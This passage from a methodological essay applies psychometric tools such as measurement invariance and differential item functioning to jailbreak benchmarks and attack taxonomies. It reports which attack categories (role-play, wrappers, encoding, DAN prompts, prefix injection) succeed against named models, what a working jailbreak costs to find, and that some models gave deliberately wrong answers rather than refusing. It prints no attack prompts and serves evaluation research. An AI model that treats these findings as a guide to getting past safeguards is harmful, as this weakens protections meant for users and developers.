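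If the classifier is given the attack prompt, suspicious detail in the prompt may lead it to label a harmless analysis as harmful. If it is given the original request instead, it may miss a harmful answer because the answer addresses the disguised version of the request. Hong and colleagues had no human labels to show which verdicts were right.

Some researchers count a jailbreak as successful only if the answer would actually work. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that splits a response into steps, checks each against web sources, and checks whether the steps are in a workable order. Of the multi-step responses that four datasets had labeled as successful jailbreaks, the judge rejected 51.0 percent from JailbreakBench, 34.7 percent from WildGuardMix, 22.1 percent from GPTFuzz, and none of the 77 from JailbreakQR.

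Wu and colleagues also collected 154 answers that models had deliberately made inaccurate instead of refusing. Five other evaluation methods counted between 57 and 96 percent of these as successful jailbreaks, and the new judge counted 42 percent. Nobody independently checked that all 154 answers were wrong. Wu and colleagues also describe the rejected benchmark labels as disagreements rather than proven errors.

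Counting an attack as successful only if the answer works doesn't remove method variance, the variation that comes from how success is measured, because more knowledgeable models would score higher on every attack even if they were no more willing to help. Counting everything except refusals avoids this problem, but it also counts nonsense and deliberately wrong answers as successes. For some requests, such as those about weapons of mass destruction, developers may want a refusal even if the answer would be wrong. Which rule to use depends on whether a category is supposed to describe a model's willingness to help or the danger of its help.

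### Separating the judge from the category

Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) describes a way to separate what a test measures from how it measures it. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the scores. For example, they might measure sociability and ambition with both a questionnaire and ratings by friends. If the questionnaire works, its sociability scores should correlate more strongly with the friends' ratings of sociability than with its own ambition scores.

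For jailbreaks, the traits could be vulnerability to role-play and to encoding, and the methods could be two judges scoring the same responses, so each language model has four scores. The invented matrix below shows the correlations between these scores across models.

| | Role-play, judge 1 | Encoding, judge 1 | Role-play, judge 2 | Encoding, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, judge 1 | 1 | | | |
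| Encoding, judge 1 | 0.60 | 1 | | |
| Role-play, judge 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1 | |
| Encoding, judge 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1 |

The judge affects the scores more than the category does. Scores for the same category from different judges correlate at 0.45, while scores for different categories from the same judge correlate at 0.60. A model's role-play score from judge 1 is therefore a better predictor of its encoding score from judge 1 than of its role-play score from judge 2.

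If we assume the influences add up, we can estimate the size of each. Scores that share neither category nor judge correlate at 0.25, so a general vulnerability explains 25 percent of the variance. Sharing a category adds 0.20 to the correlation, and sharing a judge adds 0.35. The remaining 20 percent of the variance is specific to a single score.

A study that used only judge 1 would overestimate how similar the categories are. After removing the part specific to each score, the correlation between role-play and encoding would be 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Removing the judge's contribution as well lowers it to 0.25/0.45 = 0.56.

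Using a different judge for each category causes the opposite error. Suppose the categories add nothing, but judge 1 scores all the role-play attacks and judge 2 all the encoding attacks. Two attacks in the same category would correlate at 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, and two in different categories at 0.25. A factor analysis would find two tidy factors that match the taxonomy and come entirely from the judges. (String matching may have joined AdvBench to Health-ORSC in the benchmark factors in a similar way.)

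To support the categories, the matrix would have to look different. For example, scores for the same category under different judges might correlate at 0.75, scores for different categories under the same judge at 0.40, and scores that share neither at 0.35. By the same arithmetic, the category would contribute 40 percent of the variance and the judge only 5 percent. With more than two categories, both judges' scores should also show the same categories to be most alike. If both sets of scores place persuasion closer to role-play than to encoding, for instance, that pattern is less likely to come from how either judge scores.

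The test works only if the judges tend to make different mistakes. The five evaluation methods that Wu and colleagues compared all used Gemini 3 Flash, so agreement among them could come from that model's errors. Comparing human ratings with an automated judge would be more informative. A study can also treat the number of tries and the attack settings as methods, for example by scoring each category both on a single try and on the best of 50.

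Several studies have already crossed attacks with judges, but with too few models to fill in such a matrix reliably. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models, and Liu and colleagues tested four. Hong and colleagues released a dataset of three judges' verdicts on 11 models, but even that is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.45 from one of 0.60.

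## Does a category measure the same thing in different models?

Even when the judge makes no mistakes, an attack can measure different things in different models. For example, a weak model may respond safely to an encoded request because it can't decode it, while a stronger model decodes it and refuses.

If $e$ is again the probability that a model can decode the request, and $r$ is the probability that it then refuses, the share of safe responses is

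$$x = (1-e) + e\,r.$$

A model that decodes 10 percent of requests ($e = 0.1$) and refuses 10 percent of those ($r = 0.1$) responds safely 91 percent of the time. So does a model that decodes every request ($e = 1$) and refuses 91 percent of them ($r = 0.91$). But the first model gives a harmful answer to nine out of ten requests that it decodes. If its successor decodes every request and still refuses only 10 percent of them, the share of safe responses will fall from 91 to 10 percent.

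### Four levels of invariance

Psychologists have the same problem when they give one test to different groups of people. An arithmetic test made up of long word problems, for example, partly measures reading in people who are still learning the language. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines the condition that such a test violates. If $x$ is a score, $w$ the test-taker's level on the attribute, $v$ the group and $F$ the probability distribution of scores, a test is measurement invariant when

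$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w).$$

A test measures an attribute the same way in every group if, once we know a test-taker's level on that attribute, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score. The groups can still differ in their average level. For jailbreaks, two equally resistant models should have the same chance of any given score, whoever built them.

Nobody can observe $w$ directly, so researchers usually fit a factor model to each group $g$ and compare the results:

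$$x = \nu_g + \lambda_g\,\eta + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) = \psi_g.$$

As before, $\eta$ is the factor, $\lambda_g$ is the loading and $\varepsilon$ is the leftover, which here has variance $\psi_g$. The new term $\nu_g$ is the intercept, the expected score when $\eta$ is zero. The scores have to stay in their original units, because rescaling each group to a mean of zero would erase any difference in intercepts. Invariance has four levels, and each adds a requirement to the one before.

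| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which attacks load on which factors | Whether the same categories appear |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the factors are related |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average levels on a factor |
| Strict | The residual variances as well | The scores of individual models |

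The encoded-request category can fail at the first level. If a group of weak models all have $r = 0.2$ but $e$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, their shares of safe responses range from 92 down to 60 percent, and the worst decoders get the best scores. Encoding attacks would load on a factor for decoding skill in this group, but on a factor for refusal among strong models. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, explains that researchers can't compare scale scores at all when invariance fails at this level.

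Metric invariance can fail even if every model in a group decodes equally well. The equation for $x$ has the form of a factor model for $r$, with an intercept of $1-e$ and a loading of $e$. With $e = 0.1$, a model that never refuses scores 90 percent and one that always refuses scores 100 percent. A five-point gap between two such models therefore means a 50-point difference in how often they refuse what they understand. Among models with $e = 1$, the same gap means a difference of only five points. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which analyses the European Social Survey, equal loadings give a one-unit increase the same meaning in every group, which lets researchers compare covariances and regression slopes. With unequal loadings, the covariance between encoding and role-play scores would be a tenth as large in the weak group ($e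 = 0.1$) as in the strong group ($e = 1$), even if refusals were related in the same way in both.

Unequal loadings can also result from a ceiling effect. Meredith describes how groups on different parts of the same S-shaped curve can have different loadings, because a straight line fitted to each part has a different slope. The slope of an IRT curve at a success probability of $P$ is proportional to $P(1-P)$, so it is about five times as steep at 50 percent as at 95 percent. An attack may therefore have a low loading among very safe models only because it nearly always fails on them. Fitting the IRT curve instead of a straight line avoids this problem.

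Scalar invariance fails if, for example, one developer has trained its models on a test's exact prompts. Suppose this adds 1 to the log-odds of a safe response on every prompt. A model whose underlying resistance would give it a score of 50 percent then scores 73 percent. The test can still be used to rank that developer's models against each other, but comparing their average score with that of another developer's models would be misleading.

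Strict invariance matters when someone makes a decision about a single model. For example, a rule might approve any model with a measured safe rate of at least 85 percent. If two models each have a true rate of 80 percent, but the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points for one and 8 for the other, their chances of approval are about 5 and 27 percent. Meredith raises the same concern about job applicants, because equally qualified people would have different chances of selection if a test measured one group less precisely. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance as a necessary condition for comparing constructs between groups. A study that tests only whether role-play and encoding form separate factors in each group needs only a much weaker form of invariance.

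Pooling groups can also produce a factor that reflects only the differences between them. Meredith analysed twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. Three factors fitted well when the analysis allowed for differences between the sexes. When Meredith pooled the data and ignored sex, a good fit required a fourth factor, which was "essentially uninterpretable unless one knows that it represents sex differences". Factor analyses of jailbreaks usually pool models from many developers, so one of their factors could reflect only the difference between one developer's models and the rest.

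### Why nobody can assume invariance between models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers can't assume invariance even between language models. Their example is MMLU, a broad knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law can raise a model's average score considerably, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become more intelligent. Because developers train their models on different data, the same average can mean different things. The argument applies at least as well to jailbreaks, since developers also train their models to resist them.

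Sühr and colleagues also compared people's and GPT-4's answers to a question about whether the respondent is inventive, which is meant to measure open-mindedness. The question's loading was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variance in people's answers and about 6 percent in GPT-4's. This compares variation among people with variation among runs of a single model, so it doesn't test invariance between models.

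Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk tests to 56 models to study how they differ, counting each model as one respondent. They wanted to separate real traits from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the question. Their method relies on pairs of opposite statements. A neurotic person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while a person who likes to agree will agree with both.

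If $\theta$ is a respondent's trait, $b$ the response bias and $m$ the midpoint of the scale, the expected average answers to the two kinds of question are

$$\bar R_{\text{forward}} = \theta + b, \qquad \bar R_{\text{reverse}} = 2m - \theta + b.$$

Across respondents, the two averages should correlate negatively if people differ mainly in the trait and positively if they differ mainly in bias. If trait and bias are independent, the share of the variation due to bias is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is this correlation.

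Among about 21,000 people, $\rho$ was between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five personality traits, so bias explained 9 to 16 percent of the variation. Among the language models, it was between +0.61 and +0.81, so bias explained 81 to 90 percent. Without the five models that gave the same answer to every question, the range is still about 78 to 87 percent. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones, but still more than the average person.

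Bias also made the tests look reliable. Across 29 scales and tasks, the average correlation between a test's items was highest when all the items pointed in the same direction and fell to about zero when half were reversed. Items on a one-directional test can therefore correlate strongly even if the models have no stable trait for the test to measure.

These percentages don't apply directly to jailbreak tests, because models taking them don't agree or disagree with statements. But most refusal benchmarks resemble a questionnaire without reversed questions, because refusing is always the safe response. Harmless requests can serve as the reversed questions. The correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard imply that refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests correlate at roughly 0.67 to 0.77. By Meyer and colleagues' formula, a general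 readiness to refuse would account for about 85 percent of the differences between models, and the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones for the other 15 percent. This estimate is rough because OR-Bench-Hard is unusually difficult and the formula assumes that refusal rates vary equally on both kinds of request.

### Comparing models with equal resistance

Multi-group factor models need many language models in each group. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis is simpler and compares groups one item at a time. An item shows DIF if test-takers with the same level of the attribute pass it at different rates depending on their group. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms* notes that a failure of scalar invariance indicates DIF.

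Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from "impact", which is the overall difference between two groups' results. For example, in Stewart and colleagues' HarmBench data, the 48 closed models responded safely to 78 percent of the items on average and the 33 open models to 51 percent, but no item showed clear DIF between the two groups. The open models were less safe overall, and the gap on each item was about the size expected from that overall difference.

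The usual test for DIF is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discusses it as a way to study biased test questions. Researchers sort the test-takers into bands by estimated level and compare the groups only within each band. Suppose the middle band contains 50 models from each of two groups, and each model responds once to the same role-play prompt. In group 1, 40 of the 50 responses are safe, so the odds of a safe response are 40 to 10, or 4. In group 2, 25 are safe, so the odds are 1. The odds ratio is 4, even though the models in this band have about the same estimated resistance.

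The invented table below adds a low and a high band.

| Band of estimated resistance | Group 1, safe | Group 2, safe | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 3 |
| Middle | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 4 |
| High | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 6 |

To pool the bands, let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the numbers of safe and unsafe responses from group 1 in band $s$, let $C_s$ and $D_s$ be the same numbers for group 2, and let $N_s$ be the total. The pooled odds ratio is

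$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s/N_s} = \frac{6 + 10 + 5.76}{2 + 2.5 + 0.96} \approx 4.0.$$

This is a weighted average of the three odds ratios, with weights $B_sC_s/N_s$. A band that contains only one group's models adds nothing to either sum. If we ignored the bands, we would compare 122 safe responses out of 150 with 57 out of 150, and the odds ratio would be 7.1. Part of that difference comes from group 1 having more models in the high band.

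The pooled ratio can miss DIF that changes direction. If a prompt worked better against group 1 in the low band and better against group 2 in the high band, the two effects could cancel and leave a ratio close to 1. In IRT terms, this happens when the prompt has a different discrimination in each group.

### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues used this method to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. The two groups' average scores were similar, at 87 and 89 percent. The researchers sorted the models into three bands by their estimated tendency to refuse and calculated an odds ratio for each of the 398 items.

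To decide which ratios were too large to be due to chance, they simulated 5,000 response tables in which no item had DIF and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged a real item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95 percent of those, which keeps the chance of flagging even one item by mistake to about 5 percent.

Thirteen items passed the cutoff when the researchers matched models on a single score for the whole benchmark. Only one passed when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright requests. Two passed when they matched models within the seven harm domains, and both were about cybercrime.

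The drop from thirteen to one may have happened because the single score mixes several dimensions, as Stewart and colleagues' factor results suggest. Models with opposite weaknesses can get the same overall score. If one developer's models respond safely to 80 percent of direct requests and 50 percent of copyright requests, and another's do the reverse, every direct request has an odds ratio of 4 and every copyright request has one of 1/4, even though no single request is unusual. If we match the models on direct requests alone, the DIF on those requests disappears. Meredith predicted that group differences on factors a test-maker ignores would look like item bias.

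Matching models by their score within a category can hide real differences between developers, because the score comes from the same items being tested. Suppose one developer trains its models against every role-play prompt in a benchmark, and all the prompts become less effective by the same amount. Its models' scores for resisting role-play attacks rise, and the test matches them with other developers' models that have the same high scores. No prompt stands out, so the test flags nothing, even though new role-play prompts might work as well as before. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can find items that behave differently from the rest of their category, but it can't detect a shift that affects the whole category. Matching models by their resistance to unpublished attacks of the same kind would be a better check.

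Stewart and colleagues accept that matching by category may have hidden real differences between the developers, and their more lenient counts suggest that some remain. These counts use a separate cutoff for each item, which about 5 percent of items, or 20 out of 398, should pass by chance. 94 items passed with a single score, and 50 still passed with separate scores for the three request types. So the developer differences shrank much less than the strict counts imply.

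The groups are also very small for this method. Split across three bands, the 21 OpenAI models average seven per band and the 11 Anthropic models fewer than four. If six of seven OpenAI models and two of four Anthropic models in a band respond safely, the odds ratio is 6. If one more Anthropic model responds safely, the ratio falls to 2. With so few models, the test can detect only very large differences, and an item that isn't flagged may still have considerable DIF.

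### What counts as a group?

Developer is only one way to group models. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant for one grouping but not for another, and that one that is invariant between men and women may no longer be once we divide each sex by age. A role-play score that measures the same thing in two developers' models might still measure different things in small and large models, or in models released before and after the prompts became public.

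Reasoning mode is a difficult case because one model can belong to both groups. Suppose that without extra reasoning a model decodes 40 percent of encoded requests and refuses half of those, and that with reasoning it decodes all of them and refuses 80 percent. Its share of safe responses is 80 percent in both modes, but without reasoning three quarters of those responses are safe because the model failed to decode the request, while with reasoning all of them are refusals.

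Comparing results across languages raises a similar problem. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) treats each language version of a benchmark as a group, with the same models taking every version. It argues that ordinary differential item functioning (DIF) analysis is "ill-defined" here because language itself affects how well models do. If a model gives fewer safe responses in Swahili than in English, we can't tell whether the model is less resistant in Swahili or the Swahili test is harder, so we don't know which models to match as equally resistant. The paper instead checks whether the items keep the same order of difficulty across languages. This avoids matching, but it wouldn't reveal a change that made every item harder by the same amount.

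Near-copies are a problem here too. Stewart and colleagues' eleven Anthropic models include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended thinking, and the OpenAI models include three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the simulated tables, such versions respond independently given their refusal ability, so the cutoff may have been too low. Adding more versions would not show how much developers differ in general, because the comparison would still include only two.

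With more models, researchers can at least check whether their findings depend on a few related ones. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this for five capability benchmarks and models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They kept at most five models of each family from any one uploader, then split the uploaders in half. They used one half to find items with DIF between families and the other to see how those items affected the rankings.

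The same items favoured the same families in both halves to some extent, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.59. Rescoring the models on only the half of the items with the least DIF barely changed the overall rankings. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11 to 25 percent for random sets of items of the same size. No family gained on every benchmark. Zheng and Yang note that a family label mixes architecture, training data and the habits of the people who upload the models, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the differences.

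## What goes wrong when an intuitive taxonomy is used, and what is it still good for?

Evaluators already publish scores for each jailbreak category, although nobody has shown that the categories correspond to separate weaknesses. The most complete example is version 1.0 of the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark (Maple et al., 2026), which uses an eight-category taxonomy that MLCommons had built from the text of prompts.

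### What the benchmark found

The benchmark covers eight open-weight models, three smaller and five larger. The team chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven harm categories, and sent them to every model unaltered. It then altered the same requests with twelve attacks, at least one from each technique category, and sent them again. An automated judge marked each response as safe or unsafe.

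Across all the models, the share of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08 percent on the plain requests to 18.65 percent under attack. It rose by about 21 points on average in the three smaller models, so it must have fallen slightly on average in the five larger ones. Three of those five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests.

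Maple and colleagues don't know why. These models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the altered prompts. The judge may have failed to decode some harmful responses. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. An evaluator could check for this by applying the same attacks to harmless requests.

The attacks also narrowed the differences between harm categories. On plain requests, the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56 percent for violent crimes to 20.31 percent for sexual content. Under attack, the rates for all eleven categories were between 14.78 and 22.66 percent, and sexual content was the only category whose rate fell.

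Technique categories differed more. Role-play and templates had the highest rate of unsafe responses, 35.7 percent, followed by wrappers and schemas, which put a request into a rigid format, at 32.8 percent. Rates for encoding, direct orders to ignore the rules, and both kinds of perturbation (small changes of wording) were between 12.0 and 14.9 percent, not far above the 11.08 percent for plain requests. The team suggests that framing a request as legitimate or giving it a structured format works better than changing its surface form.

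The team left the eighth category, content framing and deception, out of the results after finding that its judge couldn't handle the attack that represented the category.

### What a score from one attack can support

That left eleven attacks in seven categories. Every category has at least one attack, so at least three have only one. Outsiders can't tell which categories those are, because the team keeps the attacks secret to prevent developers from training against them.

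Each attack's own score is fairly precise. It is based on about 2,100 responses (264 requests to each of eight models), so its standard error is roughly one percentage point if we treat the responses as independent. But more responses to the same attack don't show how other attacks in its category would have performed.

Results from Hong and colleagues give an idea of how much attacks in one category can differ. Their five prompt transformation attacks had success rates from 9.0 to 56.3 percent on hosted models. Any five numbers with that range have a standard deviation of at least 17 points. If attacks in the MLCommons categories vary as much, and an evaluator picks one at random from each of two categories, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

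$$17\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1}+\tfrac{1}{1}} \approx 24 \text{ points.}$$

The highest and lowest MLCommons category scores are about 24 points apart. Two categories with the same true average would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. An evaluator would need about 23 attacks in each category to reduce the standard error to 5 points.

The attacks weren't picked at random either. For each one, the team tried several settings on separate requests and kept the settings that succeeded most often on three development models. The results for PAIR and bijection learning showed that settings can matter as much as the choice of attack. Maple and colleagues' paper on those two attacks also cites a test in which switching CodeAttack's programming language from Python to Go raised its success rate against Claude 2 from 24 to 74 percent.

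If the judge is right, a high score from one role-play attack shows that at least one attack of this kind still works on some of these models, which is enough reason for a developer to investigate. A low score is much less informative, because a different attack from the same category might have succeeded.

### The judge's errors

The team also tested its judge against human labels. The judge missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, the judge would flag at least 37.9 percent of responses as unsafe, even if every response were safe. Every published category score is lower than that. The labelled responses must therefore have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark, so nobody can use the measured error rates to correct the scores.

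The judge's errors could even account for the ranking. Suppose only 12 percent of the responses to role-play attacks were truly unsafe, and the judge caught 83.6 percent of those. It would still produce a score of 35.7 percent if it wrongly flagged about 29 percent of the safe responses. Stories and other unusual formats are hard to judge, so the judge's error rate may well be higher for role-play than for direct orders. The labelled set also contained no examples of two attacks that the team added later.

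Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They think the judge was stable enough to grade models relative to one another, but say that its errors may vary between attacks and models. They also point out that:

- the requests are not a random sample of each harm category;
- the contrast between smaller and larger models is preliminary;
- the ranking of techniques depends on the models, requests and judge;
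- one attack used a Qwen model to write its prompts, and the same model was among the eight tested.

For now they withhold each model's results by category, because they can't yet attach proper margins of error.

### An example in every category is not full coverage

A taxonomy can make a small set of attacks look comprehensive. When the MLCommons team built its tree, it required a real example for every leaf, so that no category would be purely hypothetical. That rule doesn't ensure that a benchmark with an example in every category covers the ways to attack a model, because one category can contain many different attacks. If ten unrelated flaws all make models vulnerable to role-play, a benchmark with one role-play attack may test only one of them. A developer could fix that flaw, get a perfect score and leave the other nine unfixed.

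The benchmark's documentation claims coverage only of the categories, not of the seventeen leaves below them, and its eleven attacks leave at least six leaves untested. Even this narrower claim is fragile, because a problem with one attack was enough to remove the eighth category.

Full coverage is even less realistic when techniques can be combined. Timm and colleagues calculated that the 67 components in their leaderboard can form more than 100 million valid prompts. They tested 1,500 of them and describe their taxonomy as a working set that isn't meant to be exhaustive.

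The MLCommons taxonomy is also limited to attacks that fit into a single message. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared the success rates of single-message attacks and attacks spread over longer conversations on the same models. The rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite. So even a complete test of single-message attacks could be a poor guide to how a model behaves in a longer conversation.

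### Averages of unlike attacks

A category average describes its members well only if they behave alike. In the MLCommons scores, for example, the Overt Carriers family contains role-play and direct orders, and the Encoding Abuse family contains wrappers and encoding. If we weight the two categories in each family equally, Overt Carriers averages 24 to 25 percent and Encoding Abuse 22 to 24 percent. Someone who saw only these averages would think the families were about equally dangerous and would miss the gaps of roughly 18 to 24 points within each. Role-play attacks could also differ from one another, but testing a single attack can't show whether they do.

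In the contest run by Giarrusso and colleagues, attacks from their goal-conflict family appeared in 624 conversations, of which 11.9 percent succeeded. But when students combined prefix injection, one of the family's six techniques, with other techniques, 31.1 percent of the conversations succeeded. A developer who looked only at the family average would give prefix injection too little attention.

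The mix of tasks can distort an average too. On one of the contest's nine tasks, getting the model to break an arbitrary restriction, 48 percent of attempts succeeded. Any technique that students favoured for that task would look more powerful than it was. Hong and colleagues also found that removing a single attack can change which category ranks highest.

### One weakness with several names

A taxonomy can also make one weakness look like several. Most of the conversations in the Italian contest had more than one technique label, and each success counted towards every family involved. As a result, the successes listed for the families, automatic attacks and plain requests add up to 330, although only 185 conversations succeeded. DAN prompts, for example, belong to both the fiction and goal-conflict families. If a developer blocked them, that single repair would make the model appear safer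 against both families.

Merging lists from different sources makes the problem worse. According to Giarrusso and colleagues, the techniques they call impersonation and fictional scenarios appear in other taxonomies as "cognitive hacking", "pretending" and "virtualization". A benchmark that took a category from each list could test much the same thing three times.

MLCommons avoids counting a prompt twice by giving it a single label, but prompts with different labels can still exploit the same weakness. Suppose a benchmark averages eight equally weighted categories, each with a 40 percent attack success rate, and five of them depend on one flaw. Fixing that flaw could lower the average to 15 percent. This would look like progress against most kinds of jailbreak, but attacks in the other three categories would still succeed 40 percent of the time.

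Counts of successful jailbreaks need the same caution. Timm and colleagues remove one kind of duplication by counting a jailbreak once in their overall total even if it works in several areas of harm. Of the 500 combinations their expert assembled, 385 worked reliably on Grok 4.5 in at least one area, but these were all built from the same 67 components, and the expert reused favourite components throughout. The count therefore doesn't show that Grok had 385 separate weaknesses.

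### A label is not a cause

When a role-play prompt succeeds, the role-play may not be the reason. A typical role-play prompt also differs from a plain request in its length, its format and the kind of answer it asks for, and any of these could be responsible. In the paper that introduced the MLCommons taxonomy, Maple and colleagues to some extent encourage readers to credit the role-play, because they say that classifying attacks by mechanism allows "clearer attribution of failure modes". However, they assign prompts to categories only by what an observer can see in the text.

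Separating the effect of a role-play character from the effects of the rest of the template takes a controlled comparison. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 percent of plain requests and 36 percent of requests inside a role-play template. A tester then removes the character but keeps the template's length, layout and required answer format, and the rate falls only to 33 percent. The character would account for 3 of the 26 added points, so a developer who trained the model to be wary of fictional characters would be targeting the wrong feature.

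The leaderboard data support this worry. When Timm and colleagues estimated the effect of single components across random combinations, some had no noticeable effect and others lowered the success rate. A successful jailbreak can therefore contain a technique that made it less likely to work, and an annotator may still name the jailbreak after that technique.

A low score can mislead in the same way. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that encoding may have scored poorly because some models couldn't follow the encoded requests.

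### The attacker chooses the attack

Even if a category corresponded to one real weakness, its average success rate could be a poor measure of risk, because an attacker can use whichever attack works best. Suppose ten attacks exploit the same weakness. On one model, nine succeed 2 percent of the time and the tenth succeeds 80 percent of the time, for an average of 9.8 percent. On a second model, all ten succeed 20 percent of the time. The first model looks about twice as safe, but an attacker who knows the best attack for each model would succeed four times as often on the first.

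DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the models that did better under attack in the MLCommons benchmark, but its good average against eleven attacks didn't mean that it was hard to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) found that the model refused every plain request for help with severe harms, but that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded on all of them without changes. The two studies used different requests and judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

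FAR.AI's leaderboard therefore measures the cost of finding one jailbreak that works on at least 75 percent of the requests in some area of harm. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 18 of 1,000 random combinations met this standard. Even with that 98 percent failure rate, an attacker with the same tools would need about 56 tries on average to find one that did, at an estimated cost of $278. For Grok 4.5, 63 combinations met the standard, and the estimated cost was $58.

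### Uses that don't depend on separate weaknesses

None of this is a reason to abandon taxonomies. Several of their most practical uses require only that people apply the labels consistently.

An intuitive taxonomy is still useful for deciding what to test. Without categories, collections of jailbreaks tend to fill up with well-publicised styles such as role-play, and a change in the mixture can look like a change in the model. Suppose role-play succeeds against a model 36 percent of the time and misspellings succeed 13 percent of the time. If a test is 70 percent role-play and 30 percent misspellings, the overall success rate is 29 percent. If the proportions are reversed, it is 20 percent. With labels, an evaluator can keep the mixture constant from one release to the next, or at least see that it has changed.

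A shared vocabulary also lets people discuss jailbreaks without sharing the prompts. MLCommons tells the public which kinds of attack succeeded but withholds the prompts themselves, which could help attackers or let developers train on the test. A list of categories doesn't show that a benchmark covers every kind of attack, but an auditor can use it to check what the benchmark includes and ask about what it leaves out.

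Category labels are similarly useful in records of past attacks. Maple and colleagues keep an internal file on each attack with its source, category, settings and test results. A company could keep similar records of incidents. If reports of encoded prompts increased after an update, the labels would help staff notice the trend and find older prompts to test again. This would work whether encoded prompts exploited one flaw or several, as long as staff kept the result for each prompt as well as the category total.

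### A taxonomy as an aid to detection

A taxonomy may also help software recognise jailbreaks. Giarrusso and colleagues took 91 successful conversations from their contest and gave GPT-5 only the user's messages. They asked it to name any jailbreak technique it detected, or else answer "benign". They then repeated the test with their taxonomy added to the instructions.

| | Detected with taxonomy | Missed with taxonomy |
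|---|---|---|
| Detected without taxonomy | 58 | 2 |
| Missed without taxonomy | 13 | 18 |

Detection rose from 65.9 to 78.0 percent. The difference comes entirely from the 15 conversations on which the two versions disagreed, which split 13 to 2 in favor of the taxonomy. If the taxonomy had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The size of the benefit is much less certain, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 20 percentage points. These figures assume that the conversations are independent, but they came from a class of 48 students who may have reused one another's ideas.

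A bigger limitation is that all 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so a detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100 percent. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 tell attacks from ordinary requests, or it may just have made GPT-5 more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak. Finding out would require a test that includes harmless conversations, especially ones with role-play or code.

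GPT-5 was also poor at naming the techniques. In a second test, which included all but the last of the model's replies, it identified on average 22 percent of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26 percent with it. So the taxonomy probably improved detection without GPT-5 having to sort attacks correctly, and may have worked as a list of warning signs. A list of common scams can similarly help bank staff spot fraud, even if its categories are arbitrary and many of the scams exploit the same trait in customers.

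A simple control would be to shuffle the same techniques and descriptions among the families before giving them to the detector. If detection improved just as much, the grouping contributed nothing. Even if the original grouping worked better, that would show only that the families help GPT-5 recognise attacks in text. The students' attacks had succeeded against a different model, Minerva 7B, and the experiment didn't examine why Minerva complied.

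## Could categories be derived from data, and what study would test them?

People created nearly all the categories discussed so far by reading prompts and deciding which ones seemed alike. An algorithm could form the groups instead, but researchers first have to choose what it compares. The main options are the wording of the prompts, the activations they cause in a model, and which models they jailbreak.

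These comparisons can produce different groups. Two prompts that tell almost the same story will defeat different models if one developer has trained its model against only the first, while a story and a cipher may defeat exactly the same models. Activations are specific to a single model, so groups based on them can differ from one model to another.

Only a record of which models each attack defeats directly describes how models differ in vulnerability. A prompt's wording is the same whichever model receives it, so wording alone can't show that one model is weaker than another. Activations can help explain why an attack works on one model, but they don't show which other models it defeats. Groups based on wording or activations may still predict which models an attack defeats, but researchers would have to try the attacks on many models to find out.

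### Groups based on wording or activations

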